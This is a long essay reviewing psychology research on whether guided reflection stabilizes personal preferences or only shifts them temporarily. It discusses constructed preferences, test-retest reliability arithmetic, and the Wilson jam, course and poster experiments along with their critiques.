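# Whether Guided Reflection Stabilizes Personal Preferences or Merely Shifts Them

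## What it would mean for reflection to stabilize a preference

Guided reflection is any procedure that prompts people to think about a preference or value before they state it. The prompt may be a set of questions, a briefing, a discussion with others or a written exercise. Pollsters use it with voters, hospitals use it with patients choosing between treatments, and some recent AI systems do it in conversation. People often give a different answer afterwards. Much of this work is done in the hope that the new answer is steadier than the old one and more the person's own. Researchers have been testing versions of this idea since the 1970s.

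Suppose a woman rates her support for a wind farm near her town as 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. She spends an hour reading the case on each side and writing down what matters to her, then rates it 7. A month later she rates it 5. Perhaps the hour pushed her up three points and most of that effect wore off, so the 7 mostly reflected a temporary change. Perhaps she had never thought about the question before, the hour showed her what she thinks, and she had forgotten half her reasons by the next month, so the 7 is the best record of her view. Or perhaps her answers to questions like this vary by two or three points from week to week anyway, and the hour had no effect. The three ratings fit all of these explanations, but the best single number to record for her would be 7 under the second and something lower under the other two.

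Her rating is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing. A preference ranks one option over another, as when she would rather have the wind farm than a gas plant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, so a preference always belongs to someone and involves at least two things. A value is a general aim, such as security or kindness, that a person treats as important across many situations. One of these can change without the others. If she learns that turbines kill more birds than she thought, she may support the wind farm less while caring about wildlife as much as before. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) similarly distinguishes unstable choices among actions from the moral values behind them, such as putting equality above efficiency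 when sharing out something scarce. Evidence that reflection changes people's choices is therefore weak evidence about whether it changes their values.

### Discovered or constructed

How we should expect reflection to affect preferences depends on where preferences come from. One view is that people already have them before they reflect. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want* (1980), described it as an "article of faith" among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, which careful questioning can bring out. The economist Charles Plott proposed a version of this view, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig explain in *Preference Discovery* (2019) that, under this hypothesis, people may not know their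 own tastes until they learn them from experience. One of the three had always assumed she would dislike celeriac, and learned otherwise only by eating some. If people usually learn their tastes this way, careful thought is a poor substitute for experience.

On the rival view, people often construct a preference when asked for it. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed about two decades of supporting experiments in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In one of them, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. The first gave an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips, the second a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79, and each carried some risk of a loss. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, yet 87% of those who chose the first bet then set a higher selling price on the second. If people were reporting a ranking they already had, choosing and pricing should produce the same order.

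Later experiments traced nearly two-thirds of such reversals to overpricing of the long shot, which gives some support to defenders of discovery who reply that prices are just a bad measure of preference. But "overpricing" here only means that people preferred a sum of cash to a bet they had priced above that sum. As Slovic points out, this does not show that the choice, rather than the price, reflects their true preference.

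The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preference ranking, which lets us state the disagreement more exactly. Some gaps can be filled in only one way, most naturally when the person has not yet reflected or lacks some knowledge. Others can be filled in several ways, and nothing determines in advance which one will result. Still others cannot be filled at all, as when someone cannot say whether the death of a friend would be worse than the deaths of two acquaintances.

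If there is one way to fill the gap, different sound procedures should lead the same person to the same answer, and the answer should last, since she has no particular reason to repeat a mistake she has corrected. If there are several ways, the answer should depend on the procedure (which questions came first, which considerations were vivid), and she may well give a different answer next month. If there is no way, honest reflection ends in "I can't say", although she will still give a number if a form requires one.

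A constructed preference can still be stable. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven, in *Values and preferences* (2011), point out that "constructed" covers two ideas: that a preference is sensitive to context, and that the person calculates it on the spot. Someone who calculates from the same considerations each time can get the same result. Hoeffler and Ariely, in *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), attribute a middle position to most researchers. On this view, a first-time parent choosing a stroller has to work out whether weight matters and in which direction, while a parent on the second child already knows. This seems the most sensible place to start, and it implies that reflection may affect preferences on familiar and new questions quite differently.

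### Four results that are easy to confuse

"Reflection stabilized her preference" can mean several things, and studies differ in which of them they measured.

A **shift** is a systematic change in answers that reflection produces, measured against people who did not reflect. **Persistence** is the share of a shift that remains after a stated delay, and **reversion** is the return of answers towards where they stood before the shift. **Consistency** is agreement among a person's answers to the same or logically related questions within a short time. **Stability** is how closely a person's answers to the same question match before and after a stated delay. A **better choice** is one that does better by a standard outside the answers themselves, such as later satisfaction, money earned or expert ratings, the standard used in a well-known experiment with strawberry jam.

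*The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which students' preferences became more consistent with their choices when they decided, but the gain did not last a week. The 28 students rated features of a job, such as a long commute or a private office, from −5 to +5. They then chose between two evenly matched offers, with two reminders to consider all the pros and cons carefully, and rated the features again immediately afterwards and a week later. The researchers combined the ratings into a score for how strongly they favoured the offer each student picked. The average score rose from 0.41 before the choice to 0.95 just after it, then fell to 0.10 a week later, which was not reliably different from the starting point.

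In a second experiment with 82 students, the score for one pair of jobs rose from 0.84 to 1.56, then fell to 1.01 ten minutes later. About a quarter of the change remained, too little to distinguish from zero. But the ratings of students who picked the better-paid offer in the other pair had not returned to baseline by the end of the session. Strictly, these are changes from baseline and not shifts, because every student made the choice and there was no comparison group. The questions just after the choice also named the employers, unlike the earlier and later questions. Simon and colleagues doubt that this difference in wording could have moved all the ratings in the predicted direction.

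People's choices can also become stable because they stop trying new things, even when those choices aren't good. Delaney and colleagues had 646 people repeatedly spend a budget on imaginary fruits. Until participants bought a fruit, they saw only a rough estimate of its value to them. They reversed their choices mostly in the early rounds, then settled before trying every fruit. Their lost earnings from wrongly rejecting fruits levelled off above zero.

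### A model with numbers

A simple model keeps these results apart. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, treat a survey answer as the average for that round of the survey, plus a fixed tendency of the person, plus noise. Fold the average into the person's tendency and add a term for reflection, and the result is:

answer = lasting component + shift due to reflection + noise

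The lasting component differs from person to person but stays the same each time a person is asked. The noise represents mood, inattention and whatever else happened that day. It averages zero and is drawn again each time the person is asked.

Suppose that lasting differences between people have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 4, and that noise in their answers also has a variance of 4. Two answers from the same person share only the lasting component, so the correlation between two askings is the lasting variance divided by the total, or 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. If reflection stabilizes preferences, it should raise this correlation. For example, cutting the noise variance to 1 on both occasions raises it to 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If people reflect before the first asking but not the second, the correlation is only 4/√(5 × 8), or about 0.63, so a researcher could underrate an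 exercise that worked.

If reflection also pushes everyone up by one point, and the push vanishes within the month, the group's average might run 5, then 6, then 5. The correlation between the answer just after reflection and the answer a month later is still 0.8, because adding the same amount to everyone's answer doesn't change their positions relative to one another. But every answer recorded just after reflection is one point too high, in addition to any noise. Saunders (1954), in *On the Stability of Psychological Measures*, listed changes in the mean, the variance and the ranking as separate signs of instability. *The Case for Using the Repeatability Coefficient When Calculating Test–Retest Reliability* (2013) warns that even a perfect correlation does not guarantee that two sets of scores agree.

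For a single record, the extra point adds less error than reflection removes. An answer without reflection misses the person's lasting component by a squared error of 4 on average. An answer after reflection has an average squared error of 2 (1 from noise and 1 from the shift), so it is the better record. Averaging several answers changes this, because it shrinks the noise but not a shift that returns at every session. With three answers the two methods tie at 4/3, and with four the plain answers have the smaller error, 1 against 1.25. All of this takes the lasting component as the target. If the woman would stand by her reflective answer as the one that is really hers, the extra point is not an error. Whether to treat it as one is a philosophical question that correlations cannot settle.

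Real shifts need not be uniform either. The students in the job experiment moved in opposite directions depending on which offer they took, and Simon and colleagues describe the effect as an inflation of the students' existing preferences. Such inflation can raise a correlation even if noise stays the same. If everyone's lasting component grows by half on both occasions, its variance rises from 4 to 9. With the noise variance still at 4, the correlation rises from 0.5 to 9/13, or about 0.69.

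### Why a control group, and why a later asking

People's answers change even when nobody prompts them to reflect. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six pairs came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, people changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20% of the time, most often when the case involved hard trade-offs. Some also changed how they decided. About half of them fell into two groups that relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, and Keswani and colleagues cannot tell which from the choices alone. If participants had done a reflection exercise between sessions, researchers could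 easily have attributed these changes to it.

A comparison group shows how much of a change would have happened without reflection. If a group that reflects averages 5 before, 6 afterwards and 5.5 a month later, half of a one-point shift seems to have persisted. But if a similar group that did not reflect averaged 5, 5.5 and 5.5, perhaps because of something in the news, reflection shifted the average by only half a point, and none of that shift remained after a month. Selecting people by their first answers can also mislead. If the correlation between first and second answers is 0.5 and the group average is 5, people who first answer 9 will average about 7 next time without any exercise, so a programme that enrols only people with strong opinions will seem to moderate them.

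Participants also have to be randomly assigned to reflect. In the kidney study, people who took longer over the repeated cases were slightly less stable, even with the estimated difficulty of the case held fixed. This could mean that thinking unsettles people's preferences, but it could just as well mean that people who are torn think for longer.

People need to be asked again later because ten minutes after an exercise they may simply remember what they said. Simon and colleagues padded their short-delay questionnaire with ten decoy items for this reason. Vaisey and Kiley explain that it takes at least three rounds of questions to distinguish a lasting change from a passing one. If changes last, answers close together in time should resemble each other more than answers far apart. If changes fade, the first and third answers should match as well as consecutive ones do. Vaisey and Kiley applied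 this test to 183 questions from a long-running American survey that returned to the same people about every two years. In 71% of 536 sets of answers, a fixed baseline with passing disturbances fitted best, and in 16% lasting change did. Their method detects whether anyone changed for good, but doesn't measure how much. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* measures the size of change using 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, and finds that change within persons is common but generally small.

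Those surveys did not ask anyone to reflect, and two years is much longer than a month. Still, they make reversion a reasonable default assumption, so a claim that an hour-long exercise has permanently changed someone's mind needs a later follow-up to support it. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports that most surveys collecting preferences for AI systems question each participant only once.

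## 1977 to 1993: experiments in which giving reasons changed people's choices

The simplest kind of guided reflection is asking people why they like something, which is useful only if they can tell. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people often can't. People sometimes did not notice what had influenced them, that they had responded to it, or that the two were connected. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker might, rather than by observing the cause.

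In a well-known demonstration, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings and explained their choice. They tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but they gave reasons such as quality and denied that position had made a difference when the researchers asked directly.

This experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that people usually examine such a row from left to right. Someone who prefers each new pair whenever it seems no worse than the one before will end up with the last pair, and can truthfully say she was judging quality. Similarly, someone who views four apartments between Monday and Thursday and takes the last one was not influenced by its being Thursday. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case are wrong about what introspection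 should be expected to reveal. Wilson himself conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far, according to the encyclopedia entry *Introspection illusion*.

In newer tests, people could often say what drove their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between rental homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then state how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the actual weights from the choices. Each person's stated and estimated weights correlated at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy were worse at naming the weights than the person who made the choices. About half the participants in the home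 studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the average correlations only slightly.

But these options came with their attributes already named, unlike the jams and paintings in Wilson's best-known later experiments.

### How looking for reasons could change a preference

Someone who loves a painting for reasons she can't name can wrongly tell a friend it's the colours and still love the painting. But Wilson also claimed that searching for reasons can change how much she likes it. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) describes how this might happen to someone looking at a Monet.

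Her first reaction to the Monet is warm. When someone asks her why, she looks for things she can put into words, and it occurs to her that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a rather boring subject. Neither point had much to do with her first reaction, but now that she has them in mind, she gives them more weight and pays less attention to whatever she can't describe. Her attitude shifts to match what she has said. Over the next few weeks she stops thinking about colours and haystacks, goes back to her usual way of weighing up pictures, and likes the Monet again.

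This could flip a choice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose she gives an art poster 8 for atmosphere, which is hard to describe, and 3 for subject matter, which is easy to describe. She gives a funny cat poster 3 for atmosphere and 8 for subject matter. Atmosphere normally makes up 80% of her judgment, so the art poster scores 7 (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3) and the cat poster 4. If giving reasons cuts the weight on atmosphere to 40%, the art poster falls to 5, the cat poster rises to 6, and she chooses the cat poster. When her usual weights return, she rates the poster she chose at 4 and the one she turned down at 7.

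Here, preferences shifted and then reverted completely. As with the wind farm, the numbers alone don't show that the old answer was better than the new one. To reach that conclusion, Wilson and colleagues openly assume that people left to themselves often weigh things up in a way that leaves them satisfied, even if they couldn't describe how.

Wilson and colleagues accept that people asked for reasons often just produce ones that support their first reaction, so nothing changes. They take this objection from Benjamin Franklin, who joked that a reasonable creature can find a reason for anything it has a mind to do. Their claim is about cases where the points that come to mind most easily conflict with the first reaction, which they think is more likely when people know little about the subject. Attitudes to a can opener should be unlikely to change, because there are few plausible reasons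 for liking one and they are probably the real ones. Even a mistaken reason gives people no cause to change their minds if it supports their first reaction, as when someone who likes a painting wrongly credits its colours.

### Jams and courses

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested the idea on 49 college students with five strawberry jams. Experts had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th in a larger set, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's teaching demonstration of the experiment. After tasting the jams, half the students wrote why they liked or disliked each one. The other half wrote why they had chosen their university major, so that both groups spent the time writing. Then all the students rated the jams.

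The researchers measured how closely each student's ratings followed the experts' order. The average correlation was 0.55 among students who gave no reasons and 0.11 among those who did. A student who moved the experts' favourite down to third place and swapped their bottom two would score 0.6, and students who ordered the jams at random would average zero. Ben Newell and David Shanks repeat the 0.55 and 0.11 figures in the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from their book *Open Minded*.

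With only five jams, one student's score is very rough. Random orderings produce scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average for a group of about 25 would typically be off by about 0.1, and the difference between two such groups by about 0.14. A gap of 0.44 is about three times that, so it is unlikely to be pure luck. The experiment shows that giving reasons moved students' ratings away from expert opinion, but it doesn't show whether the new ratings would have lasted, because nobody tasted the jams again a month later.

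The second experiment concerned a decision that mattered more to the participants. Wilson and Schooler asked 243 students about courses they could take the following semester, and compared their preferences with student evaluations of the courses, which served as expert opinion. Some students gave reasons for their preferences, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with the evaluations than those of students who did neither.

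The harm to the second group is surprising, because rating every attribute should stop one easily worded point from crowding out the rest. Wilson and Schooler think that giving reasons drew students' attention to poor criteria, whereas rating every attribute made their judgments more moderate, so that the courses seemed more alike. Suppose a student cares almost entirely about the quality of teaching, and one course scores 9 on it and another 4. If she also rates four attributes on which the courses are equal, and counts all five equally, the 5-point gap in teaching becomes a 1-point gap in the average score. A passing mood could then tip the choice. So an exercise can avoid the problem with giving reasons and still leave people with a vaguer preference than before.

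How bad either result is depends on how much authority the experts have. Students who have taken a course probably know something useful about it, but it's harder to see why anyone should defer to a panel of jam tasters. Wilson and colleagues ask "what is the harm?" if the experts prefer Brand A and we prefer Brand B.

### Posters

The 1993 poster study measured choices against the choosers' later satisfaction instead of experts' judgments. Forty-three female undergraduates at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and had done well in a pretest. The other three were humorous and had done much worse: a cartoon of animals rising in a hot-air balloon, and two photographs of cats, one with the caption "Gimme a Break".

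Wilson and colleagues randomly chose 22 of the women to write down why they liked or disliked each poster. The other 21 wrote about their major, their choice of university and their career plans. Everyone then rated the posters from 1 to 9. Just before each woman left, the experimenter unexpectedly told her she could take home a copy of whichever poster she liked best. The experimenter left the room while she chose.

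On average, the women who had not given reasons rated the Monet 7.5, the Van Gogh 6.6, and none of the humorous posters above 4.0. Those who had given reasons rated both paintings about a point lower and the humorous posters one to just over two points higher. Of the 21 women who had not given reasons, 20 chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

The women's written reasons fit the mechanism well. They gave about two reasons for liking each humorous poster and one for disliking it, compared with 1.6 and 1.2 for each painting. Their reasons therefore slightly favored the humorous posters, although almost every woman in the control group wanted a painting. An assistant scored the attitude that each woman's reasons implied, and these scores correlated with her own ratings at 0.93 on average.

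At the end of the semester, about 25 days later for most of the women, a caller reached 40 of the 43 without knowing which group each had been in. The caller asked whether they still had the poster (and had them read out the manufacturer's name as proof), whether they had hung it up, whether they would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it and what price they would want for it. On a combined scale where zero was the average for all the women, satisfaction averaged 0.26 among controls and −0.26 among reason-givers. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 50.

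This answers the objection about experts, because it doesn't require anyone to believe that Monet is better than a cat on a rope. The women who gave reasons said they were less happy with something they had picked themselves. The more analytical group was therefore less satisfied, contrary to the warning from psychologists such as Irving Janis and Leon Mann in the 1970s that people who fail to decide analytically will be the ones who regret it. Wilson and colleagues find this especially striking because people tend to like things more once they have chosen them. That tendency may matter less than they suggest, since in the job experiment described earlier the boost disappeared within a week.

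They also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that giving reasons had put the women off posters in general. But the reason-givers rated the poster they later took at least as highly as controls did, and the difference in satisfaction remained after adjusting for those ratings. The second was that giving reasons had made the women's preferences less distinct, as evaluating every attribute had done for the courses. But the distance between each woman's highest and lowest ratings was about the same in both groups. The reason-givers' choices also matched their ratings from a few minutes earlier about as well as the controls' did, so measuring only consistency within the session would not have revealed a problem.

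A problem arises when we ask which women were dissatisfied. The table below uses a plain average of the five answers, so its numbers differ slightly from the group averages above. The liking scores include three women the caller did not reach.

| Gave reasons? | Poster taken | Women reached | Liking before choosing (1–9) | Later satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Painting | 19 | 7.85 | 0.23 |
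| No | Humorous | 1 | 9.00 | −0.17 |
| Yes | Painting | 14 | 8.50 | −0.10 |
| Yes | Humorous | 6 | 8.25 | −0.45 |

If the mechanism is right, the disappointed women should be those who gave reasons and took a cat or a cartoon. They were the least satisfied, but there were only six of them. The 14 who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied than controls who took one. Based on the table's figures, the lower scores of these 14 account for more than half of the overall gap in satisfaction between the women who gave reasons and the controls. The mechanism doesn't obviously predict this, because a woman who took a painting should be content with it once she goes back to weighing its qualities as she usually does.

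Some of these 14 might have ended up with the painting they would normally have liked second best. Or writing down a picture's faults may have made them easier to see for weeks afterwards, which would be a lasting effect of reflection and the opposite of reversion. Chance is another possible explanation. The women's choices determined which of the four rows they were in, so comparing rows no longer compares randomly assigned groups. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this and note that one of their cells contains a single person. Their main result does not depend on the breakdown, because it compares everyone who gave reasons with everyone who didn't.

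Nobody asked the women to rate all five posters a second time, either. Wilson and colleagues found lower satisfaction with the chosen poster and inferred that the old taste had come back. A second rating would have shown this directly if the reason-givers' ratings of the paintings had risen back towards 7 and their ratings of the cats had fallen towards 4. Wilson and colleagues accept that their explanation still needs a more direct test. In the terms set out earlier, the study measured a shift and one kind of better choice, but not persistence.

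### Fading flavours and the wish to look consistent

Newell and Shanks don't dispute the numbers from the jam study, but they doubt that it shows thinking to be bad for decisions. One of their objections is that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing any reasons, so they were describing flavours from memory, where flavours blur together. They may have fallen back on whatever was easiest to recall, such as how chunky a jam was. The students who gave no reasons also had a delay before they rated the jams, so the delay alone can't explain the difference between the groups. But having to explain blurred memories might well distort ratings more than the blurring alone does.

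A footnote in the original paper gives this some support. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings followed the experts' more closely. The MIT Press Reader extract rightly draws no strong conclusion from so few students. By the arithmetic above, an average over five students could easily be off by 0.22, half the size of the effect in question.

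The poster study is more informative on this point because the women sat about three metres from the posters as they wrote and did not have to rely on memory. Giving reasons still changed their ratings and choices. Fading flavours may have made the effect on jam larger, but a similar effect can occur without them.

Newell and Shanks also object that people may have wanted to look consistent. The jam ratings closely matched the reasons students had written, and students who expected the experimenter to compare the two may have matched them deliberately. Wilson and colleagues guarded against this in the poster study. They told the women in advance that they would not have to hand in their reasons, and the experimenter later dropped the sheets in a bin. The women posted their ratings through a slot in a covered box. They picked their posters alone, from rolls with only the blank side showing,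 and the researchers worked out each choice by counting the rolls left. Eight of the 22 still took a humorous poster.

Despite all of this, people may have wanted to be consistent in their own eyes. But that hardly competes with Wilson's explanation, because it may be how people's attitudes come to fit the reasons they have just given. And a wish for consistency, public or private, does not explain why those reasons favoured the cats to begin with.

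Both complaints are weaker against the course study, which had the most participants and did not depend on memory for flavours. Courses have attributes that people can name, as did the homes and films in Morris and colleagues' experiments, yet giving reasons still led students away from the better-rated courses. This is evidence against the idea that reflection is safe whenever options have such attributes. Knowing accurately how one has been weighing attributes may not keep those weights from changing.

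Newell and Shanks have a stronger objection to how people have used the jam study, which has become a standard illustration of the idea that we should trust the unconscious. The students who gave no reasons were presumably evaluating the jams too, and we can't tell from the experiment how they did it. The claim that people choose better while distracted is a separate one and needs its own evidence. Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making." Wilson and colleagues also list several limits. Their participants reflected only briefly, although making people give reasons four times produced about as much change as doing it once. Dwelling on a feeling without explaining it doesn't seem to disrupt attitudes in the same way. And people would be better off changing some first reactions, such as racial prejudice or a terror of public speaking.

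### Whether anyone has repeated the studies

Searches of the web and PubMed, a biomedical research database, found no direct replication of the jam study or the poster study, though they may have missed one. The teaching demonstration by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel is not a replication because it explains the jam procedure and presents the original results but reports no new participants. *Thinking too much or too little* (Tordesillas and Chaiken, 1999) returned to the choice of college courses but modified the procedure to examine why the effect occurs, so it is a follow-up rather than a direct replication. By the time *Reflections on Conscious Reflection* (Halberstadt and Wilson, 2008) appeared, researchers had also studied how reflection affects predictions, such as whether a team will win its next game. Predictions can be checked against outcomes without choosing experts to judge them,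 but they aren't preferences.

A direct replication would be valuable because the original samples were small. With 20 women in each group, the gap in satisfaction had to exceed about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The observed gap was about 0.73. When a study can only detect large effects, the effects it reports tend to be overestimates, so the direction of the poster result is more trustworthy than its size. If the true gap were half as large, a new study would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers could also ask everyone to rate all five posters before giving reasons, just afterwards and a month later, to see directly whether the old tastes return.

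## 1989 to 2022: who is affected by giving reasons, and whether values move too

Giving reasons, a task psychologists call reasons analysis, does not change everyone's mind. Fourteen of the 22 women who explained their feelings about the posters still took home a painting. Wilson, Kraft and Dunn found in 1989 that the effect depends on how much people know. According to a summary of that study by Wilson and colleagues, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after explaining them, but knowledgeable people did not. The knowledgeable people's reasons were mostly consistent with one another, while the others gave more mixed reasons that were more likely to conflict with their initial view.

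A small calculation shows why mixed beliefs matter. Suppose two voters support a new tax, and each has ten beliefs about it but can think of only three when asked why. If nine of the first voter's beliefs favour the tax, at least two of any three must favour it, so she can't talk herself out of her view. If only six of the second voter's beliefs favour it, three picked at random will be mostly unfavourable one time in three.

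Wilson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the poster study, using the number of art courses each woman had taken as a stand-in for knowledge. They had this information for 35 of the 43 women. The average ratings were as follows.

| Art courses taken | Posters | Gave no reasons | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Paintings | 7.39 | 5.56 |
| Fewer | Humorous | 3.63 | 6.08 |
| More | Paintings | 6.25 | 6.50 |
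| More | Humorous | 4.17 | 4.97 |

Among women who had taken fewer courses, a nearly four-point preference for paintings disappeared, while the preference among those who had taken more shrank by about half a point. Reason-givers' later satisfaction was 0.75 lower than controls' among the less experienced women, compared with 0.16 lower among the others.

A sample of 35 women is too small to establish these differences, though they look large. A gap this big between the two levels of experience would arise by chance about one time in ten for the ratings and one time in seven for satisfaction. Wilson and colleagues also report a stronger-looking result from a test that compares the satisfaction of less experienced women who gave reasons with that of the other three groups. But two of those three groups gave no reasons, so the test would tend to find a difference even if giving reasons had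 disappointed more and less experienced women equally.

The evidence that knowledge protects people therefore comes mainly from the political study, which did not assign participants' level of knowledge. People who follow politics may hold firmer views because they care more or have defended those views more often. Still, the finding fits the idea that people construct their preferences mainly when a question is unfamiliar.

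### What comes to mind

In the poster study, ratings moved mostly towards the cats. If people had thought of their beliefs at random, giving reasons would have moved some ratings one way and some the other. Wilson attributed the shift to the reasons that came to mind most easily. Wilson, Hodges and LaFleur tested this explanation in 1995 by making either favourable or unfavourable thoughts more memorable before asking for reasons. People who gave reasons then changed their attitudes in the direction of those thoughts.

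Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, a review of research on how well people know themselves, add that people don't realize their list of reasons is incomplete. They report, for example, that people tend to prefer the letters in their own names. Hardly anyone has a reason for this preference, and it vanishes when researchers ask people to consider why they like each letter.

This matters for stability because what comes to mind changes from day to day. Giving reasons may lower the woman's rating of the wind farm if she has just read a story about dead birds, or raise it if she has just read one about heating bills. Reflection of this kind would make her answer depend more on the day. If it raised the noise variance in the earlier model from 4 to 6 on both occasions, the correlation between the first and second answers would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

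It also matters whether an attitude rests mainly on feelings or on beliefs. Someone can love riding a motorcycle and believe it's foolish. Asking her why she likes it makes her think about her beliefs, while asking how it feels makes her think about the thrill. Murray Millar and Abraham Tesser proposed that behaviour, too, can follow mainly from feelings or mainly from beliefs, as Millar and Millar (1998) explain in *The effects of prior experience and thought on the attitude-behavior relationship*. On this account, an attitude should predict behaviour best when both rest on feelings or both rest on beliefs. If a mother rates board games after listing her reasons, her ratings might be a good guide to which one she buys to teach arithmetic but a poor guide to which one she plays with friends.

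Millar and Tesser found in 1989 that thinking beforehand weakened the link between attitudes and behaviour only when people's feelings and beliefs conflicted. As with the finding about political knowledge, reflection changes little when everything a person might think of supports the same answer.

Wilson and colleagues report that focusing on how one feels, rather than why, can strengthen the feeling, and several studies found that people's attitudes predicted their behaviour better afterwards. But Wilson and Dunn describe a rival explanation from Paul Silvia and Guido Gendolla, who argued that looking inward makes people keener to act consistently with what they have said. If so, better prediction doesn't show that people have understood their feelings better.

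Some suggestive evidence supports another alternative, vividly imagining a situation. In experiments that Wilson and Dunn review, some participants listened to a detailed description of a situation, such as a competitive video game, and imagined how they would feel in it. Their stated motives then closely matched the motives that researchers had inferred from stories the participants told about pictures. Without the exercise, stated and inferred motives were unrelated.

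### Thinking without explaining

Unguided thought instead tends to make people who like something like it more and people who dislike it dislike it more. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) had 64 students rate fictitious people on a scale from −7 to +7. Each student saw descriptions made up of either four or eight adjectives. The researchers then picked four descriptions that the student had rated 3 or 4 points from neutral, two liked and two disliked. After rereading each one, the student spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or answering unrelated questions, then rated the person again. Ratings became more extreme 52% of the time after thinking and 39% of the time after the distraction.

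The difference came almost entirely from the shorter descriptions. With four adjectives, ratings moved an average of 0.53 points away from neutral after thought, and 0.34 points towards it after distraction. With eight, they moved 0.125 points towards neutral in both groups. The researchers selected descriptions by their first ratings, which made some movement towards neutral likely, but they did this for both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them.

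Tesser and Cowan's explanation is that people add thoughts that fit their first impression. For example, people who are told that someone is honest and warm infer that he is also loyal, so they like him more. The fewer facts they start with, the more room they have to do this. However, students who had spent 90 seconds thinking did not list more thoughts that agreed with their attitude when they listed their thoughts after the second rating. Tesser and Cowan suspect that the listing task was at fault, partly because it had no time limit, so students could add thoughts they hadn't had when they gave the rating. In *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011) later proposed that people's judgments about their own thoughts contribute to the effect, as well as the number of thoughts they have.

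*Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification* (2005), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Connecticut, summarizes the literature as predicting that mere thought should make attitudes more extreme and giving reasons should make them less so. The second prediction is too simple, because the women who gave reasons in the poster study spread their ratings about as widely as the controls did but favoured different posters.

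The difference may lie in where people start. Tesser and Cowan told students to form an overall impression and then let them dwell on it, so new thoughts could follow from the impression. People who have to write down reasons must look for separate points, some of which may not fit their overall impression. Both kinds of reflection seem to have more effect on people who have little information.

More extreme ratings can easily be mistaken for more stable ones because, as in the earlier model, they can raise the correlation between the first and second ratings without reducing noise. Tesser and Cowan also took their second rating within minutes, so their experiment doesn't show whether the students' stronger feelings lasted until the next day.

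### When the questionnaire is itself an exercise

Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that repeatedly expressing an attitude makes it more extreme, even without an instruction to think about it. If they were right, a survey that asks the same question several times could change the attitude it is meant to measure.

An experiment by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft, published in 1993, illustrates this worry. Participants considered the person they were dating, a subject much more important to them than jam. Over repeated sessions, some gave reasons for how the relationship was going, while controls only answered detailed questions about it. Those who gave reasons changed their attitudes, and the change persisted, unlike the shifts that Wilson expected to fade. But by the end, the controls' attitudes had changed just as much.

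Perhaps the repeated sessions kept the reasons fresh, so that participants had no chance to return to their usual views. If so, we can infer little from the persistence about what happens after a single exercise. The result for the controls is harder to interpret. Answering a question such as "How often do you argue?" doesn't require explaining a feeling, but it can still remind a participant of a recent argument. Detailed questions may therefore have worked as a slower form of reflection. Alternatively, the relationships were new and may have changed during the study, and everyone's attitudes may have changed with them.

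Comparing the two groups can't show which of these explanations is right. Suppose people would have rated their relationships 7 on average if nobody had questioned them, and giving reasons and answering detailed questions each lowered the average to 6. Because the two groups' averages would match, a researcher might conclude that giving reasons had no lasting effect. Comparing them with a third group, questioned only at the end, would have revealed the one-point drop. If the third group had instead averaged 6 too, the passage of time would be the better explanation.

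*Introspection on Romantic Relation Generates Attitudinal Change* (2013) also reports that attitudes changed when people spent three sessions listing and discussing their motives for being in a relationship. All the participants had been with their partner for more than two years, so the newness of the relationship is a less likely cause. But there were only 24 participants, too few to confidently separate the effect of discussing motives from the effect of repeated ratings.

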